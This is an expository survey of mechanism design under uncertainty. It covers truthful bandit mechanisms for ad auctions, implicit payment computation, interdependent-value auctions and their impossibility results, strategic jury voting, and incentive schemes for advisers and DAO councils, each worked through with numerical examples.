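*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies a website that chooses which ads to show its users. Each advertiser has one ad and a private value per click, and bids once at the start. In each of T rounds, the mechanism shows one ad and observes whether the user clicks it. The advertisers pay at the end. At first, neither the website nor the advertisers know any ad's click rate, the probability that a user who sees the ad will click it. These rates matter to every advertiser because the mechanism uses what it learns about them to choose between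 ads.

If advertisers were honest, this would be a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm balances trying options to learn about them (exploration) against using the one that looks best (exploitation). Babaioff and colleagues require honesty to be optimal for every click realisation, meaning every possible list of which ads users would click in which rounds. Advertisers then need no beliefs about click rates, don't have to be risk neutral about clicks, and never regret being honest. The VCG mechanism can't provide this guarantee because it has to find the allocation with the highest expected welfare, which depends on the unknown click rates.

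A two-round example shows why the payments are difficult. An incumbent bids 10 per click and a challenger bids 6. The higher bidder's ad appears in the first round. If that is the incumbent's ad, it also appears in the second round. If it is the challenger's, it appears again only if the first user clicks it.

The incumbent wins and gets two clicks. For honesty to be optimal, the incumbent must pay 6 for each click that they would have lost by bidding below 6. Such a bid would have got them no clicks if the first user would have clicked the challenger's ad, and one click otherwise. The correct payment is therefore 12 in the first case and 6 in the second. But the first user never saw the challenger's ad, so there is no way to determine which payment is correct.

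Either guess gives someone a reason to lie:

- If the mechanism always charges 12, an honest incumbent with a value of 10 gains 8. If the first user would have ignored the challenger's ad, the incumbent could have bid below 6, received one click for free and gained 10.
- If the mechanism always charges 6, an incumbent with a value of 4 can bid 10, get two clicks worth 8 and gain 2. If the first user would have clicked the challenger's ad, an honest bid would have gained nothing.

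Babaioff and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that a deterministic mechanism for two advertisers can avoid this problem only by separating exploration from exploitation, so that bids don't affect which ad appears in any round whose clicks influence later choices. A simple mechanism of this kind shows the ads in turn for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the bids are, and then gives every remaining round to the ad with the highest estimated value, based on the bids and the clicks in those first rounds.

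Separating the two phases increases regret, which is the expected loss in total value compared with always showing the best ad. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3) for mechanisms that separate the phases, but only in proportion to √T for the best bandit algorithms. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000 over a million rounds. The difference is even larger when one ad is clearly better than the others, because good algorithms then have regret proportional to only log T. Choosing at random between mechanisms that separate the phases doesn't help.

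### One run for both allocation and payments

The payment problem can be solved in principle if honesty only has to be optimal on average over the clicks. Babaioff and colleagues show that payments based on observed clicks can then have the correct average for every set of click rates. But with n advertisers and T rounds, a single charge can reach (4n)^T times the bid, which is more than a billion times the bid for two advertisers and ten rounds.

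Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, use a lottery instead. The missing information is what would have happened if an advertiser had bid less, so their mechanism occasionally lowers the bid itself:

1. Keep each advertiser's bid with probability 1 − μ, where μ is a small number. Otherwise, multiply it by a random factor between 0 and 1.
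2. Run the allocation rule once, using these bids.
3. Charge each advertiser their original bid for every click they received. If the mechanism lowered their bid, refund them 1/μ times this amount.

To see why this works, let C(u) be the number of clicks an advertiser would get with a bid of u. The payment that makes an honest bid of b optimal is

b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(u) du.

The integral equals b times the average of C(u) over bids between 0 and b. Running the rule at one random bid in this range therefore gives an estimate that is correct on average. The mechanism does this only with probability μ, so it multiplies the refund by 1/μ.

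However, lowering some of the bids creates a new allocation rule, and the payments have to be correct for that rule. The mechanism therefore treats a lowered bid as a new bid that it may lower again in the same way. Together, these reductions multiply the original bid by γ^(1/(1 − μ)), where γ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The table shows this method applied to the incumbent's bid of 10, with μ = 0.1. The challenger's bid is left at 6 for simplicity. Negative numbers are payments to the incumbent.

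| Incumbent's bid | Probability | Payment if the first user would click the challenger's ad | Payment if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 0.900 | 20 | 20 |
| Falls, but not below 6 | 0.037 | −180 | −180 |
| Falls below 6 | 0.063 | 0 | −90 |
| Average | | 11.4 | 5.7 |

The averages are close to 12 and 6, although the challenger's ad appears in only about 6 percent of runs. They are slightly lower because the incumbent now has a small chance of losing.

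An honest advertiser never pays more than their clicks are worth, but the payments vary widely. In the example, the incumbent pays the full value of the clicks 90 percent of the time and gains only from rare, large refunds. A smaller μ changes the allocation less but makes the refunds larger. Babaioff and colleagues cite a proof by Wilkens and Sivan that no method offers a better trade-off in the worst case, and suggest that a seller who runs many separate auctions could bear the risk.

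The mechanism is truthful in expectation over its own lottery for every click realisation, as long as a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's clicks under the original rule. Babaioff and colleagues prefer averaging over a lottery to averaging over clicks because the designer controls the lottery, whereas agents may have their own beliefs about how users behave.

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, doesn't meet this condition. If users would ignore either ad in the first round and click either ad in the second, an advertiser may do better by bidding low to lose the first round and win the second. The guarantee that a higher bid won't reduce clicks holds only on average.

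Babaioff and colleagues therefore designed another algorithm, NewCB, which drops an ad once its highest plausible value is below another ad's lowest plausible value. It assigns rounds to the ads in turn and learns about each ad only from that ad's own rounds. If a round's ad has already been dropped, the algorithm shows one of the remaining ads instead and ignores the result. A higher bid therefore never reduces an advertiser's clicks, whatever users do. Regret is still only about √T.

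NewCB is deterministic, so the larger regret of deterministic truthful mechanisms must come from the missing payment information. The result also shows that mechanisms that are truthful in expectation can outperform universally truthful ones in a natural problem. Dobzinski and Dughmi had proved such an advantage only for an artificially restricted auction.

### When an advertiser has several ads

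A shop may advertise both boots and sandals and value a click on each ad differently. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, prove that a mechanism can make essentially no use of such an advertiser's bids if truthful bidding must be optimal for every click realisation.

Suppose a single round has one advertiser, with an ad for boots and an ad for sandals, and a user who would click only the boots ad. The mechanism shows the boots ad if the advertiser reports values of 3 for a click on boots and 1 for a click on sandals. It shows the sandals ad if the advertiser reports 4 for boots and 5 for sandals.

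- An advertiser with true values of 4 and 5 gets nothing by being honest, and a click worth 4 by reporting 3 and 1. To prevent this lie, the mechanism must charge at least 4 more for a report of 3 and 1 than for a report of 4 and 5.
- An advertiser with true values of 3 and 1 gets a click worth 3 by being honest, and nothing by reporting 4 and 5. To keep this advertiser honest, the difference must be at most 3.

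No payments satisfy both conditions, even if the mechanism knows what the user would click.

The same conflict arises whenever bids affect the choice of ad. If two reports lead to different choices, a third report in which every value is higher than in both must lead to a different choice from at least one of them. Compared with that one, some ad is less likely to appear even though the advertiser bid more for it. If users would click only that ad, no payments can make honesty optimal. With one ad per advertiser, the mechanism avoids the conflict by showing an ad more often when its bid rises.

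If the mechanism has to show an ad in every round, a lone advertiser's bids therefore can't affect which of their ads it shows. A mechanism that can leave rounds empty or give them to other advertisers has slightly more freedom, but a deterministic one must still ignore an advertiser's bids once they are all above some level. A randomised mechanism's worst-case guarantee for one advertiser is no better than that of picking one of their ads at random.

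Babaioff and colleagues then require honesty to be optimal only on average over the clicks, for every possible set of click rates. Advertisers still don't need to know the rates, but this version assumes that each ad's rate stays fixed and that clicks are independent. Designing a good mechanism remains difficult. VCG needs to know the rates, and choosing the best lottery from a fixed range, as Dobzinski and Dughmi did, is no better than showing ads at random if the range doesn't depend on the rates.

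Their own rule first shows ads at random for a fixed number of rounds. After that, it picks each ad with a probability equal to

(the bid for the ad × its clicks in the first phase) / (the number of rounds in the first phase),

and uses any remaining probability to pick an ad at random. Bids can't be higher than 1. For the payments, the mechanism uses the earlier method of occasionally lowering bids, but multiplies all of an advertiser's bids by the same factor.

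With at least two advertisers, the rule does better than a random choice whenever some ads are worth more per showing than others. After the first phase, the average improvement per round, before the small loss from lowering bids, equals the variance of the ads' expected values per showing. For example, if two advertisers each have two ads, worth 0.8 and 0.2 per showing, the rule achieves 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for a random choice and 0.8 for the best ad. If all the click rates are ten times lower, the rule achieves only 0.0509, compared with 0.05 for a random choice and 0.08 for the best ad. Babaioff and colleagues describe their result as a small step and leave finding the best possible mechanism as an open problem.

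### Agents who learn their values by experience

The advertisers in these models know what a click is worth to them, but Kandasamy and colleagues study agents who don't know an option's value until they try it. In each round, a cloud computing provider might assign each customer a service level and a price, and the customer then reports how well the service worked. A false report can affect the customer's service and prices in every later round, so customers have more opportunities to manipulate the mechanism than if they bid only once.

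Let U be a customer's total utility over T rounds if they are always honest, and let U′ be their total utility under some other strategy. Kandasamy and colleagues define two versions of truthfulness, both of which must hold whatever the other customers do:

- **Almost sure:** U′ is no greater than U, with probability 1, for every strategy and every T.
- **Asymptotic, in expectation:** for every strategy, the expected value of U′ − U grows more slowly than T, so the average gain per round from lying tends to zero.

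Even the almost-sure version averages somewhat, because each round's utility depends on the service's expected performance, not its actual performance. But the comparison must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, whereas the version in expectation also averages over those results. Voluntary participation is defined in the same two ways, requiring either that an honest customer's total utility is never negative or that any average loss per round disappears in the long run.

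Their mechanism, VCG-Learn, satisfies the versions in expectation. It alternates between free trials, in which every customer tries every service level, and increasingly long periods in which it applies the VCG mechanism to estimated values. If the estimates use only reports from the trials, the total expected gain from lying grows at most in proportion to about T^(2/3), so with a thousand times as many rounds, the limit on the average gain per round is about ten times lower. Using reports from the other periods as well reduces the losses that honest customers might suffer, but the limit on gains from lying then holds only if the other customers are honest.

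Learning would cause losses even if everyone were honest, because a customer's VCG price depends on the best outcome for everyone else if that customer were absent, which may be very different from the outcome the mechanism chooses. Kandasamy and colleagues compare any mechanism that has to learn the values with VCG under known values, measuring total welfare, the customers' utility and the provider's utility. They prove that, in the worst case, at least one of the three must fall short by an amount that grows as fast as T^(2/3).

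They consider it reasonable to expect honesty when agents gain very little by lying, especially from agents who may not know their own values. Babaioff and colleagues are more doubtful about approximate truthfulness, arguing that agents may tell large lies even for small gains, and that agents who expect others to lie may have more reason to lie themselves.

### When agents disagree about the odds

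Unlike the mechanisms above, the rules studied in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2017) require each agent to report their probabilities for the states as well as their values for the outcomes. The group then chooses a plan, which specifies an outcome for each state. As in Gibbard's work, a strategyproof rule makes honesty optimal whatever the others report, but here agents calculate expected utility using their own probabilities.

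Ann and Bob are planning an event in the town square, and their plan can depend on the weather. Ann values a concert at 1, a film at 0.9 and a market at 0, while Bob values the market at 1, the film at 0.9 and the concert at 0. Initially, Ann chooses the event for wet weather and Bob chooses it for dry weather. They swap if Ann reports that dry weather is more likely and Bob reports that wet weather is more likely.

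Ann believes there is a 70 percent chance of dry weather, and Bob believes there is a 60 percent chance of wet weather.

| | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Without the swap | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| With the swap | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the swap. Ann's report about the weather matters only if Bob is willing to swap, and in that case she wants to swap exactly when she thinks dry weather is more likely. She therefore has no reason to lie, whatever Bob reports. If it rains, however, she gets the market and wishes she had refused, so honesty is optimal on average over the weather but not in every state.

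Bahel and Sprumont characterise all strategyproof rules that never choose, in any state, an outcome that everyone likes less than some other available outcome. With at least three outcomes, every such rule gives each state to one agent and picks that agent's favourite outcome there. The designer can assign states in three ways:

- **Fixed:** the designer decides in advance who gets each state.
- **One agent chooses:** an agent gets whichever set of states they consider most likely from a fixed menu, and another agent gets the rest.
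- **Swap by consent:** two agents start with fixed sets of states and exchange them if each considers the other's set more likely.

With more than two states, the designer can also divide the states into groups and use a different method or pair of agents for each group.

Like random dictatorship, these rules can't choose a compromise such as the film, which is nobody's favourite. Reported values affect the plan only by identifying each agent's favourite outcome, so the rules can't account for how strongly anyone prefers it.

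One agent's choice can't divide a group of states among three people, because the agent also cares who gets the states they give up. In an example from Bahel and Sprumont, an agent gets the state they report as most likely, and that choice also determines how the other two states are divided between two other people. The agent gives the three states probabilities of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36, has the same favourite outcome as the second person, and values the third person's favourite at 0.

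If the agent is honest, they get the first state and the second person gets the second state, so the agent's expected utility is 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64. If the agent claims the third state is most likely, they get that state and the second person gets the first, which raises the agent's expected utility to 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88.

For lotteries with known probabilities, only random dictatorship satisfies similar conditions. When agents have their own beliefs about the states, they can exchange states in ways that each considers an improvement.

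*Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) weakens the efficiency condition, requiring only that the rule choose any plan that everyone considers best. It also lets the available outcomes differ between states. Agents can then exchange only states with the same available outcomes. If rain made the market impossible, for example, Ann and Bob could no longer swap.

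## When each agent holds part of the evidence about a shared quality

Ann and Bob could treat the plot of land as if it were certain to be worth its expected value, because neither had private evidence about the groundwater. Now suppose each has drilled a test hole in a different corner and kept the result secret. The plot's value to Ann depends partly on what Bob found, so their values are interdependent.

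### The winner's curse

In a simple example, two bidders compete for an item worth s₁ + s₂ to either of them. Bidder 1 knows only the signal s₁, and bidder 2 knows only s₂, so neither knows the item's value. The signals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is a common-value auction because the item is worth the same to both bidders.

A bidder with a signal of s expects the item to be worth s + 1/2. Suppose both bid this amount in a second-price auction and bidder 1 wins. The price is s₂ + 1/2, so bidder 1 gains

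(s₁ + s₂) − (s₂ + 1/2) = s₁ − 1/2.

The winner loses money whenever their signal is below 1/2, which happens in a quarter of auctions. For example, a bidder with a signal of 0.4 expects the item to be worth 0.9. But they win only if the other signal is below 0.4, when the item is worth 0.6 on average. This is the winner's curse, which Ann now faces too.

Bidders can avoid the curse by bidding what the item would be worth if they only just won. The other signal would then equal their own, so the item would be worth 2s. If both bid 2s, the winner pays twice the lower signal and gains the difference between the two signals, which is never negative. The winner's average gain is 1/3, compared with 1/6 if both bid s + 1/2.

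### Honesty that relies on the other bidder's honesty

In the matching direct mechanism, both bidders report their signals, and the one with the higher report gets the item and pays twice the lower report. Suppose bidder 2 is honest. If s₁ is higher than s₂, an honest bidder 1 gains s₁ − s₂, and no other winning report would change the price. If s₁ is lower, winning would require paying 2s₂ for an item worth s₁ + s₂, so bidder 1 is better off losing. Honesty is optimal for every pair of signals, so the mechanism is ex post incentive compatible.

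It does not make honesty a dominant strategy. Suppose s₁ is 0.6 and s₂ is 0.2, but bidder 2 falsely reports 0.5. An honest bidder 1 wins, pays 1 for an item worth 0.8, and loses 0.2. Bidder 1 would have done better with any report below 0.5.

Another payment rule gives only Bayesian incentive compatibility. The higher report still wins, but the winner pays their own report. A bidder with signal s who reports r wins with probability r, and the item is then worth s + r/2 on average. The expected gain is

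r(s + r/2 − r) = rs − r²/2,

which is highest at r = s. But a bidder with a signal of 0.6 who knew that the other signal was 0.2 would report just over 0.2 and pay about a third as much.

No auction of this item can make honesty a dominant strategy and still respond usefully to the signals. Feng and Wu (2026) prove in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* that if honesty were dominant, a bidder's report could not affect that bidder's chance of winning. To see why, suppose bidder 2's report is fixed, and reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises bidder 1's chance of winning by q and expected payment by m. Bidder 2's true signal could still be anything from 0 to 1.

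- If bidder 1's signal is 0.6, the item might be worth only 0.6, so honesty requires m to be at most 0.6q.
- If bidder 1's signal is 0.5, the item might be worth 1.5, so honesty requires m to be at least 1.5q.

Both conditions can hold only if q is zero. When signals vary continuously, the same problem arises no matter how little the other bidder's signal matters, because the designer can always compare two signals that are closer together. The problem disappears if signals come in large enough steps. For example, if the other bidder's signal counts for a tenth as much as one's own and all signals are multiples of 0.1, an efficient auction can make honesty a dominant strategy.

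### When an efficient auction exists

In the common-value example, total welfare is the same whoever gets the item, but who gets it matters when bidders' values differ as well as depend on each other's signals. Suppose the item is worth s₁ + s₂/2 to bidder 1 and s₂ + s₁/2 to bidder 2, so the bidder with the higher signal should get it. A generalised VCG mechanism calculates each bidder's value from all the reports and gives the item to the bidder with the highest value. The winner pays what the item would have been worth to them at the lowest report that would still have won. Here the price is 1.5 times the lower signal, and truthful reporting is ex post incentive compatible for the same reason as before.

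This method works under a single-crossing condition, which Chung and Ely (2019) state in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*. For any bidder and any rival, if every signal except the bidder's own is fixed, the bidder's value minus the rival's may cross zero at most once as the bidder's signal rises, and only from below. A higher signal can then turn the bidder from a loser into a winner, but never the reverse. Feng and Wu credit the result to Eric Maskin (1992) and to Partha Dasgupta and Maskin (2000).

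Suppose instead that refiner 1 has tested an oil field and knows that it contains an amount t, between 0 and 1. The field is worth t + 0.4 to refiner 1 and 2t to refiner 2, who has no private information. Refiner 1 should get the field if t is below 0.4, and refiner 2 should get it otherwise. Let x be the extra amount refiner 1 pays for winning.

- If t is 0.2, refiner 1 should win and values the field at 0.6, so x can be no more than 0.6.
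- If t is 0.6, refiner 1 should lose but values the field at 1, so x must be at least 1 to stop them from reporting 0.2.

No payment satisfies both conditions. Averaging over refiner 2's signals would not help either, because refiner 2 has none.

This kind of failure may be common. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, consider bidders who all hold evidence about the same state of the world but have different amounts at stake. If refiner 2 earns twice as much per barrel as refiner 1, good news from refiner 1's test raises refiner 2's value more than refiner 1's. A widely used version of the crossing condition rules this out, so the condition holds only if both refiners earn the same amount per barrel.

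Even when the condition holds, the mechanism relies on bidders expecting one another to report honestly. In the example where the other signal counts half, suppose bidder 1 always reports 1 and bidder 2 always reports 0. Bidder 1 wins every time and pays nothing. Bidder 2 could win only by also reporting 1, and would then pay 1.5 for an item that is never worth more than that. Neither can gain by changing their report, although the item often goes to the bidder who values it less.

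Chung and Ely find that the generalised VCG mechanism usually has many such equilibria. But with two bidders, only the efficient one survives if bidders repeatedly rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. With three or more bidders, this result requires a stronger condition. In a symmetric linear model, the condition is that a bidder's own signal affects their value more than all the other bidders' signals combined.

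### When one number can't describe the evidence

The single-crossing condition assumes that each bidder's information is a single number, which is often untrue. A bidder for an oil field may know something about the oil, which matters to every bidder, and something about their own refinery, which matters only to them. As Bikhchandani notes, other bidders care only about the bidder's estimate of the common part, so one number can't summarize the bidder's information both for the bidder and for the others.

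Suppose each bidder has a private part p and a common signal c, and the item is worth p₁ + c₁ + c₂ to bidder 1 and p₂ + c₁ + c₂ to bidder 2. The common signals add the same amount to both values, so the bidder with the higher private part should win. But bidder 1's willingness to pay depends only on the sum of p₁ and c₁. Bidder 1 therefore has the same preferences over prices and chances of winning when p₁ = 0.6 and c₁ = 0.2 as when p₁ = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.6. If p₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the efficient rule would give bidder 1 a 60 percent chance of winning in the first case and a 20 percent chance in the second.

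Payments could make all bidders with a sum of 0.8 indifferent between those two chances. But a bidder with a slightly higher sum would then insist on a chance of at least 60 percent, and one with a slightly lower sum would accept at most 20 percent. The chance of winning would have to jump this way at every possible sum, which is impossible because it can't exceed 100 percent.

Maskin observed this obstacle in 1992. Jehiel and Moldovanu's *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (1999, published in Econometrica in 2001) shows that it remains even if the other bidder's signal barely affects one's own value. The result rules out Bayesian as well as ex post incentive compatibility. It holds even when the designer can spend any amount of outside money, so the difficulty does not come from having to balance the budget.

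Their main theorem covers cases in which each signal concerns a different option. Suppose two towns have to put a shared hospital at site A or site B. Town 1 has surveyed both sites, with results x for A and y for B. These add x to its value for A and y to its value for B. The result for A also adds x to town 2's value for A, but the result for B doesn't affect town 2's values.

Town 1 cares only about x − y, whereas the group should care about 2x − y. Results of 0.4 and 0.2 give town 1 the same preferences as results of 0.6 and 0.4, since A is better by 0.2 in both cases. For the group, however, the surveys favour A by 0.6 in the first case and by 0.8 in the second. As in the auction, no payments can make town 1's reports lead to different chances of choosing A in the two cases, except at isolated values of x − y. Efficiency and honesty are compatible only if

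(town 1's weight on x) / (town 1's weight on y) = (the group's weight on x) / (the group's weight on y).

With more than two options, the proof starts from an honest agent's expected utility as a function of all their signals. As the signal about option A rises, this utility grows at a rate equal to the signal's weight in the agent's own payoff times the chance that A is chosen. The total gain from raising two signals can't depend on which one rises first. The effect of the signal about B on the chance of A must therefore equal the effect of the signal about A on the chance of B, when both are weighted by the agent's own stakes. Under an efficient rule, the two effects are equal when weighted by the group's stakes instead.

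The two ratios agree if values are private, or if everyone's payoffs respond equally to each signal. Otherwise, they agree only by coincidence. With one signal per agent, the equation becomes an inequality. Options that make the agent's own payoff respond more strongly to the signal must also make total welfare respond more strongly. Many combinations of payoffs satisfy this, and the payments then don't depend on the prior. Jehiel and Moldovanu assume independent signals in their impossibility theorems, and they suspect that side bets of the Crémer-McLean kind could sometimes avoid the impossibility.

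*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that, for almost all payoff functions, the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive compatible are constant when signals have several dimensions and values are interdependent. Constant rules ignore the agents' evidence, so giving up on efficiency would not generally let a designer use that evidence in this setting.

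The reason is that payments have to work for all the agents at once. If agent 2's signals are fixed, the mechanism in effect sets agent 1 a price for getting A instead of B, so the border between the signals that lead to A and those that lead to B must follow one of agent 1's indifference curves. If agent 1's signals are fixed, the same border must follow one of agent 2's indifference curves. Jehiel and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold only if certain rates at which agents trade off one signal against another are equal, and almost no payoff functions satisfy the resulting differential equations.

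This second result need not apply to auctions, because it relies on agents caring about what others receive. For example, a seller could ask bidder 2 for c₂ and sell the item to bidder 1 at a price of 1 whenever p₁ + c₁ + c₂ is at least 1. Bidder 2 never gets the item, so if they don't care whether bidder 1 does, they have no reason to lie. If bidder 2 were a competitor who would suffer if bidder 1 got the item, they would understate c₂ to prevent the sale. Bikhchandani showed that useful mechanisms exist more generally for private goods.

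### Settling payments after the results are in

In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model, the designer sets all payments as soon as the agents report their signals. Claudio Mezzetti showed in 2004 that setting payments later can restore efficiency. In his mechanism, agents first report their signals, and the designer chooses the best option according to those reports. The agents then experience the outcome and report how much it was worth to them. Each agent receives the total that the others reported in this second round, minus an amount that the agent can't influence.

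In the oil example, after getting the field, refiner 2 would discover that it was worth 2t and report this amount. Refiner 1 would receive 2t if refiner 2 got the field, and t + 0.4 from the field otherwise. Refiner 1 therefore wants the field to go to whoever values it more, and reports t honestly to ensure this. The number of signals no longer matters because the payments are based on the actual effect on others instead of an effect predicted from reports.

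The method has two weaknesses. Payments have to wait until the agents know what the outcome was worth, which could take decades for an oil field. Agents also gain nothing by being honest in the second round, since their reports then affect only other people's payments. Refiner 2 loses nothing by reporting zero, and if refiner 1 expects this, refiner 1 no longer has an incentive to be honest in the first round.

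If everyone can see whether a project succeeded, the designer doesn't need the second round. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) studies companies that need to hire contractors and hold different evidence about each contractor's reliability. A data centre that charges £10 and always finishes the job may be a better choice than one that charges £5 and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The paper's mechanism combines everyone's reports about reliability and makes payments depend on whether the job succeeds. This makes honest reporting compatible with an efficient choice, partly because the agents have no direct interest in who else gets a job.

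### When each agent's evidence matters little

McLean and Postlewaite argue that the conflict may be too small to matter. They measure an agent's informational size, which is roughly how much the agent's signal is expected to change the probabilities of the possible states, given everyone else's signals. An agent whose signal barely changes these probabilities can't gain much by misreporting it.

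Suppose an oil field is equally likely to be rich or poor, and each agent's test is right 80 percent of the time. With three agents, changing one test result moves the estimated probability that the field is rich by 0.32 on average. With 21 agents, it moves the estimate by only 0.003, because the other 20 tests almost always leave little doubt about whether the field is rich. The sum of these effects over all the agents also falls, from about 0.95 to 0.06.

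A small reward can then outweigh the gain from lying. For example, the designer could pay each agent an amount w for matching the report of another agent chosen at random. If the others are honest, a true report matches 68 percent of the time and a false one 32 percent of the time, so an honest agent earns 0.36w more on average. If lying about the test would otherwise gain an agent at most 0.01, w = 0.03 is enough. Unlike Crémer and McLean's side bets, these payments are small and never negative.

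McLean and Postlewaite prove that adding small payments to a generalised VCG mechanism makes it Bayesian incentive compatible when every agent is informationally small. In their model, informational size falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, so the total of these payments tends to zero. Honesty is also optimal ex post with a probability of at least 1 − ε. An agent would therefore pay at most ε times the largest possible gain to spy on the others, and a designer who knows that spying is expensive can ignore the risk of it. The result allows multidimensional signals because honesty need be optimal only in most realisations.

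To set the rewards, the designer has to know how signals depend on the state. McLean and Postlewaite (2024), in *Information Requirements for Mechanism Design*, drop this requirement in an auction where nobody knows exactly how accurate anyone's test is, including their own. Bidders first report their test results, and only those who agree with the majority may continue. The seller usually holds a second-price auction among them, but with a small probability gives the item to one of them at random.

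A bidder who wants to continue should report what they saw, because that is their best guess about what most others saw. The free draw gives even bidders with little hope of winning the auction a reason to want to continue. With many bidders, honesty is optimal for most of them if the others are honest and nobody makes a bid that is never better than some other bid and sometimes worse. The seller also collects nearly all the surplus. McLean and Postlewaite acknowledge that the auction has other possible outcomes, which may be less desirable.

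### Jurors with the same goal

Splitting evidence among voters can distort their votes even when they all want the same thing. Suppose three jurors must decide whether a defendant is guilty. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror forms a private impression that is right 80 percent of the time. All three want the verdict most likely to be correct, and a conviction requires a unanimous vote.

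Suppose a juror has an impression of innocence and expects the other two to vote according to their impressions. This juror's vote matters only if both of the others vote to convict. In that case, two jurors have an impression of guilt and one has an impression of innocence, so guilt is 80 percent likely and the juror should vote to convict.

If every juror reasoned this way and always voted to convict, the votes would carry no information. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors with an impression of innocence vote to convict two times in seven. The table compares the results with those of a majority vote.

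| Rule | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, votes follow impressions | 51% | 1% | 25% |
| Unanimity, equilibrium votes | 63% | 8% | 22% |
| Majority, votes follow impressions | 90% | 10% | 10% |

In this example, jurors vote sincerely under majority rule because a vote matters only when the other two are split, and the juror's own impression should then decide. But this depends on the prior. If guilt is 90 percent likely beforehand, it is still 69 percent likely when the other two are split and the juror's own impression is of innocence, so that juror should vote to convict.

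*Binary Decisions in DAOs* (Braz, Correia and Poças, 2026) summarises the classic results. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that sincere voting is generally not an equilibrium, even when voters have identical preferences. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that unanimity does worse than majority rule when voters are strategic.

The problem comes from the voting rules, since a direct mechanism avoids it when all agents have the same goal. The court could ask jurors for their impressions and convict whenever the reports make guilt more likely than not. With a prior of 90 percent, this means convicting unless all three jurors report innocence. Every juror wants the verdict that the evidence supports, and honest reports produce it, so the mechanism is ex post incentive compatible.

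### When goals differ slightly

This solution fails if the agents' preferences differ even a little. In *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) study two agents choosing between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one. Each agent has a signal between −1 and 1 and values the risky option at their own signal plus half the other's.

Suppose agent 1's signal is −0.3. Agent 2 prefers the risky option if their own signal is above 0.15, but agent 1 prefers it only if agent 2's signal is above 0.6. A rule that chooses the risky option only when both agents prefer it would choose it if agent 2's signal is 0.8 but not if it is 0.4. Agent 2 wants the risky option in both cases, so with a signal of 0.4 they would report 0.8. To prevent this, the rule must make the same choice for both signals. Similar comparisons connect all the other cases, so the rule must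 always make the same choice.

Feng and colleagues prove that only constant deterministic rules are ex post incentive compatible here. This also holds for any weight on the other agent's signal strictly between 0 and 1. When there are only two options, allowing lotteries doesn't help. A dictator who decides using only their own signal may wish they had reported something else after learning the other agent's signal. But if the signals are independent and average zero, the dictator does best on average by reporting truthfully, so dictatorship is Bayesian incentive compatible.

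### Advisers who all want the same answer

Averaging can do more than protect dictators. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision maker who relies on advisers who share a bias towards accepting a project. The advisers' signals are independent, so she can't check one report against another, and she can't pay them.

In one example, two advisers each have a signal of −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely. Accepting the project gives the decision maker the sum of the signals, and gives each adviser that sum plus 3. The advisers therefore always want her to accept. If one adviser knew both signals, that adviser's advice would be worthless.

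With two advisers, she can do better by always accepting when the reported sum is 0, accepting with probability 1/3 when it is 1 or 2, and never accepting when it is negative. The table shows the expected payoff of an adviser whose signal is −1 when the other adviser is honest.

| Report | Other signal is −1 | Other signal is 0 | Other signal is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
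| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |

Exaggerating helps an adviser if the other signal is low, but if it is high, the reported sum becomes so high that the project will probably be rejected. On average, the adviser gains nothing by lying. An adviser who knew that the other signal was 0 would gain by lying, so the rule is only Bayesian incentive compatible. It gives the decision maker an average payoff of 4/27, compared with zero if she ignores the advisers, but it requires her to reject many of the best projects.

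Best and colleagues then divide a fixed amount of information among more and more advisers. In the limit, the optimal rule rejects the project if the reported quality is too low or extremely high, and accepts it otherwise. The decision maker still does worse than if she knew the signals herself. Informational smallness doesn't solve the problem here because each signal adds something that no other signal contains, whereas in McLean and Postlewaite's model the others' evidence makes any one agent's evidence nearly redundant.

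A similar trade-off arises when a health authority wants as many people as possible to accept a vaccine or a donated organ, but each person will accept only if they think it is good enough. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026) studies this problem when everyone has some evidence about the good's quality and the designer can't use payments. The designer could persuade a pessimist by offering the good only when other people's evidence is very favourable. But optimists would then pretend to be pessimists, so that they would receive it only when it was almost certainly good.

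The best Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism excludes some pessimists, even when everyone would accept if they saw all the evidence. Sato and Shirakawa also find that requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy leaves only a trivial solution.

### Paying a council for success

Braz and colleagues propose a payment scheme for councils that govern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on rules written as blockchain programs. Council members may have private interests in a decision and beliefs about which option would be better for the organisation. The mechanism starts with VCG payments, which make members report how much they prefer one option to the other. After the decision takes effect, a program measures whether it succeeded, for example by checking the treasury's growth, and members receive or pay money based on the result.

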